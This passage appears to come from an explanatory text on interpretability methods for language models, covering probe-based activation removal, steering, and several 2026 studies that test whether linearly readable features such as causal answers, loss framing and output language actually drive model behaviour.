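Removal is the simplest intervention. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues erased a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's activations, let the model continue, and measured how its predictions of missing words changed. Linear erasure subtracts from the activations their component along the probe vector:

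h′ = h − (⟨b, h⟩ / ‖b‖²) b

The reading ⟨b, h′⟩ is then zero on every input. Another probe may still find the property, so the experimenter trains a new one on what remains, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe beats chance. Elazar and colleagues found that probing accuracy for a property was a poor guide to whether BERT used that property to predict words.

A removal test that erases the component of the activations along a probe vector can also change the readings of other features. In the earlier example of cats and happiness, the cat probe has weights (1, −1). A text about a cat has activations (1, 0), and erasing the component along the probe vector turns them into (0.5, 0.5). The happiness probe, with weights (0, 1), now returns 0.5 for a text that isn't happy. If the model's output changed, the cause might be the altered happiness reading rather than the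 removal of the cat feature. Subtracting ⟨b_cat, h⟩a_cat would avoid this because it removes exactly what the cat feature added, but it requires the representation vector a_cat as well as the probe vector b_cat.

Any large change to the activations can also disrupt a model, so experimenters should compare the effect with that of removing random directions.

### A causal answer that the model doesn't give

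In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) trained linear probes on questions where the stated evidence agrees with common sense, then tested them on 80 questions where the two conflict, for example in an imaginary world where smoking prevents lung cancer. In open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probes gave the answer the evidence supports at least 96.9 per cent of the time. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35 to 52.5 per cent of the time.

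The gap is too large for the probe's capacity to explain, since probes trained on shuffled labels scored 30 to 36 points lower. But Ding and Zhang concede that the labels partly coincided with the format of the question, so some of the 96.9 per cent may come from reading the format. In stricter tests on six families of controlled questions, the probe made no errors when its training data included every family. When they left two families with matching surface statistics out of the training data, the probe's accuracy on one of them fell to 8.3 per cent, although the model still answered every question in that family correctly.

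They also intervened on Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models with this gap, at layer 27:

- They removed the main direction in which paired questions with opposite answers differed. The difference between the model's next-word predictions for the two questions shrank by 96.3 per cent. Removing a random direction had almost no effect.
- They changed only the component along this direction. The accuracy of the spoken answers moved by 2.5 points at most.
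- They replaced the whole activation vector with one from a matching common-sense question. On 42 questions that the model had got wrong, it now answered 57.1 per cent correctly.

Ding and Zhang conclude that the model uses the direction internally, but that the direction alone doesn't control the answer. The first result is weaker than it looks, because they chose the direction that captured most of the difference between the paired questions, so removing it was bound to make the two more alike. Another method, which erases everything linearly readable about the answer, reduced the difference by only 21.6 per cent. The third result is also hard to interpret, because layer 27 is almost the last in this model, and copying a whole vector there is almost the same as copying an answer.

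When Ding and Zhang asked the 7-billion-parameter model a yes-or-no question, it scored 26.3 per cent, but when they asked it to choose between two arrows labelled A and B, it scored 98.8 per cent. The model could evidently use the evidence to choose an arrow but not to answer yes or no. Anyone who claims that a model uses a feature therefore has to specify which output it uses the feature for.

### Paper losses and realised losses

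In experiments, people tend to take more risk after a loss on paper than after one they have paid. Walsh and Barkett (2026) looked for this effect in language models in *Representation Without Control*. The models' bets depended on how the prompt described earlier gains and losses, but not in the way people's do.

Walsh and Barkett then looked for the distinction between open and settled outcomes in Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google. They took 756 pairs of prompts that differed in this way and computed the difference of means at layer 18. On new pairs of the same kind, the settled version had the higher reading 91.1 per cent of the time. On the 324 pairs that asked for a bet or an investment, it did so 80.6 per cent of the time.

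The readings predicted little of the model's behaviour once the experimenters controlled for the topic, the amount and other properties of the prompts. Without these controls, the model bet 84 Swiss francs more, on a scale from 1 to 1,000, when the reading was one standard deviation higher. With them, the difference was only 5 francs and was not statistically significant. Within matched pairs, the difference in readings had a correlation of 0.07 with the difference in bets.

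Steering didn't change the bets reliably either. Walsh and Barkett added the direction at several strengths on the same 648 prompts. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs, but the median change was always zero. Subtracting the direction should have lowered the average bet, but instead raised it by 12 francs.

The choice of vector is unlikely to explain this failure, because the difference of means is usually the better kind for steering. The experiment covered only one model, one layer and one token position, and many of the steered responses were in the wrong format, so other explanations remain possible. More basically, Gemma was right only 52 per cent of the time when Walsh and Barkett asked it to classify each situation as open or settled, barely better than guessing. If a model can't express a distinction when asked directly, there is little reason to expect the distinction to affect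 its bets.

### Switching the output language

The language of a text is also easy to read from a model's activations, and in this case intervention worked. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) ran 20,000 sentence pairs through both Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, found the directions of greatest variation at each layer, and kept the one that best separated the two languages. He then added this direction to the activations while the model generated text, and measured the share of Chinese characters in the output. The table gives the results for Qwen at layer 18 of 24.

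| Prompt language | No steering | Language direction | Random direction of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0% | 99.4% | 2.7% |
| Chinese | 89.0% | 0.1% | 86.6% |

The comparison with random directions rules out general disruption as the cause. Steering also switched the output between English and Spanish, so the effect isn't limited to a change of script. In one example, Llama refused a harmful request in Spanish, and under steering it refused in English.

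These results show that later layers respond to the direction. They are less conclusive about what the direction does when the model runs normally, because the steering in the table was five times the average difference between the two languages. Weaker steering often worked too. At layer 17, three times the average difference gave 94.9 per cent Chinese with little repetition.

Removing the direction is a better test of what the model normally relies on. At the last layer of Qwen, removal cut the share of Chinese characters in the output for Chinese prompts from 89.0 to 17.6 per cent, and the model mostly wrote in English instead. At early and middle layers, removal made no difference. Perhaps the information was also present in other directions, or later layers recovered it from earlier tokens. A removal test at a single layer can therefore miss a feature that the model uses.

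Srivastav found his direction by looking at variation and didn't train a probe, so the study doesn't show that a probe vector would have worked as well. The choice of language may also have been an easy case, because it affects almost every word a model writes, while the difference between a paper loss and a settled one affects few words, if any.

### When a linear probe fails

A poor probe score does not show that the model lacks the feature. Linear probes trained to label discs as black or white did badly on the Othello model, although probes trained with other labels could read the whole board. The feature may also be at another layer or token position, or the probe may have had too few training examples.

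Ding and Zhang's probe failed on a family of questions that the model answered perfectly, so the information must have been present at some point in the computation. Pimentel and colleagues' result for Turkish shows that nonlinear readouts can mislead in the same way.

Lee and colleagues add that researchers who assume linearity and test only linear methods can't tell whether a nonlinear one would have found more. Trying several readouts makes a negative result stronger, but the result still applies only to those readouts and the data used to train them. Proving that a feature is absent would require finding two inputs with different values of the feature but identical activations. Toy layers, such as the single neuron described earlier, have such pairs, but in a large trained network they are probably very rare. A feature that no one can read may therefore still be present, in differences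 too small or too complicated for any practical readout, including the network's own later layers.
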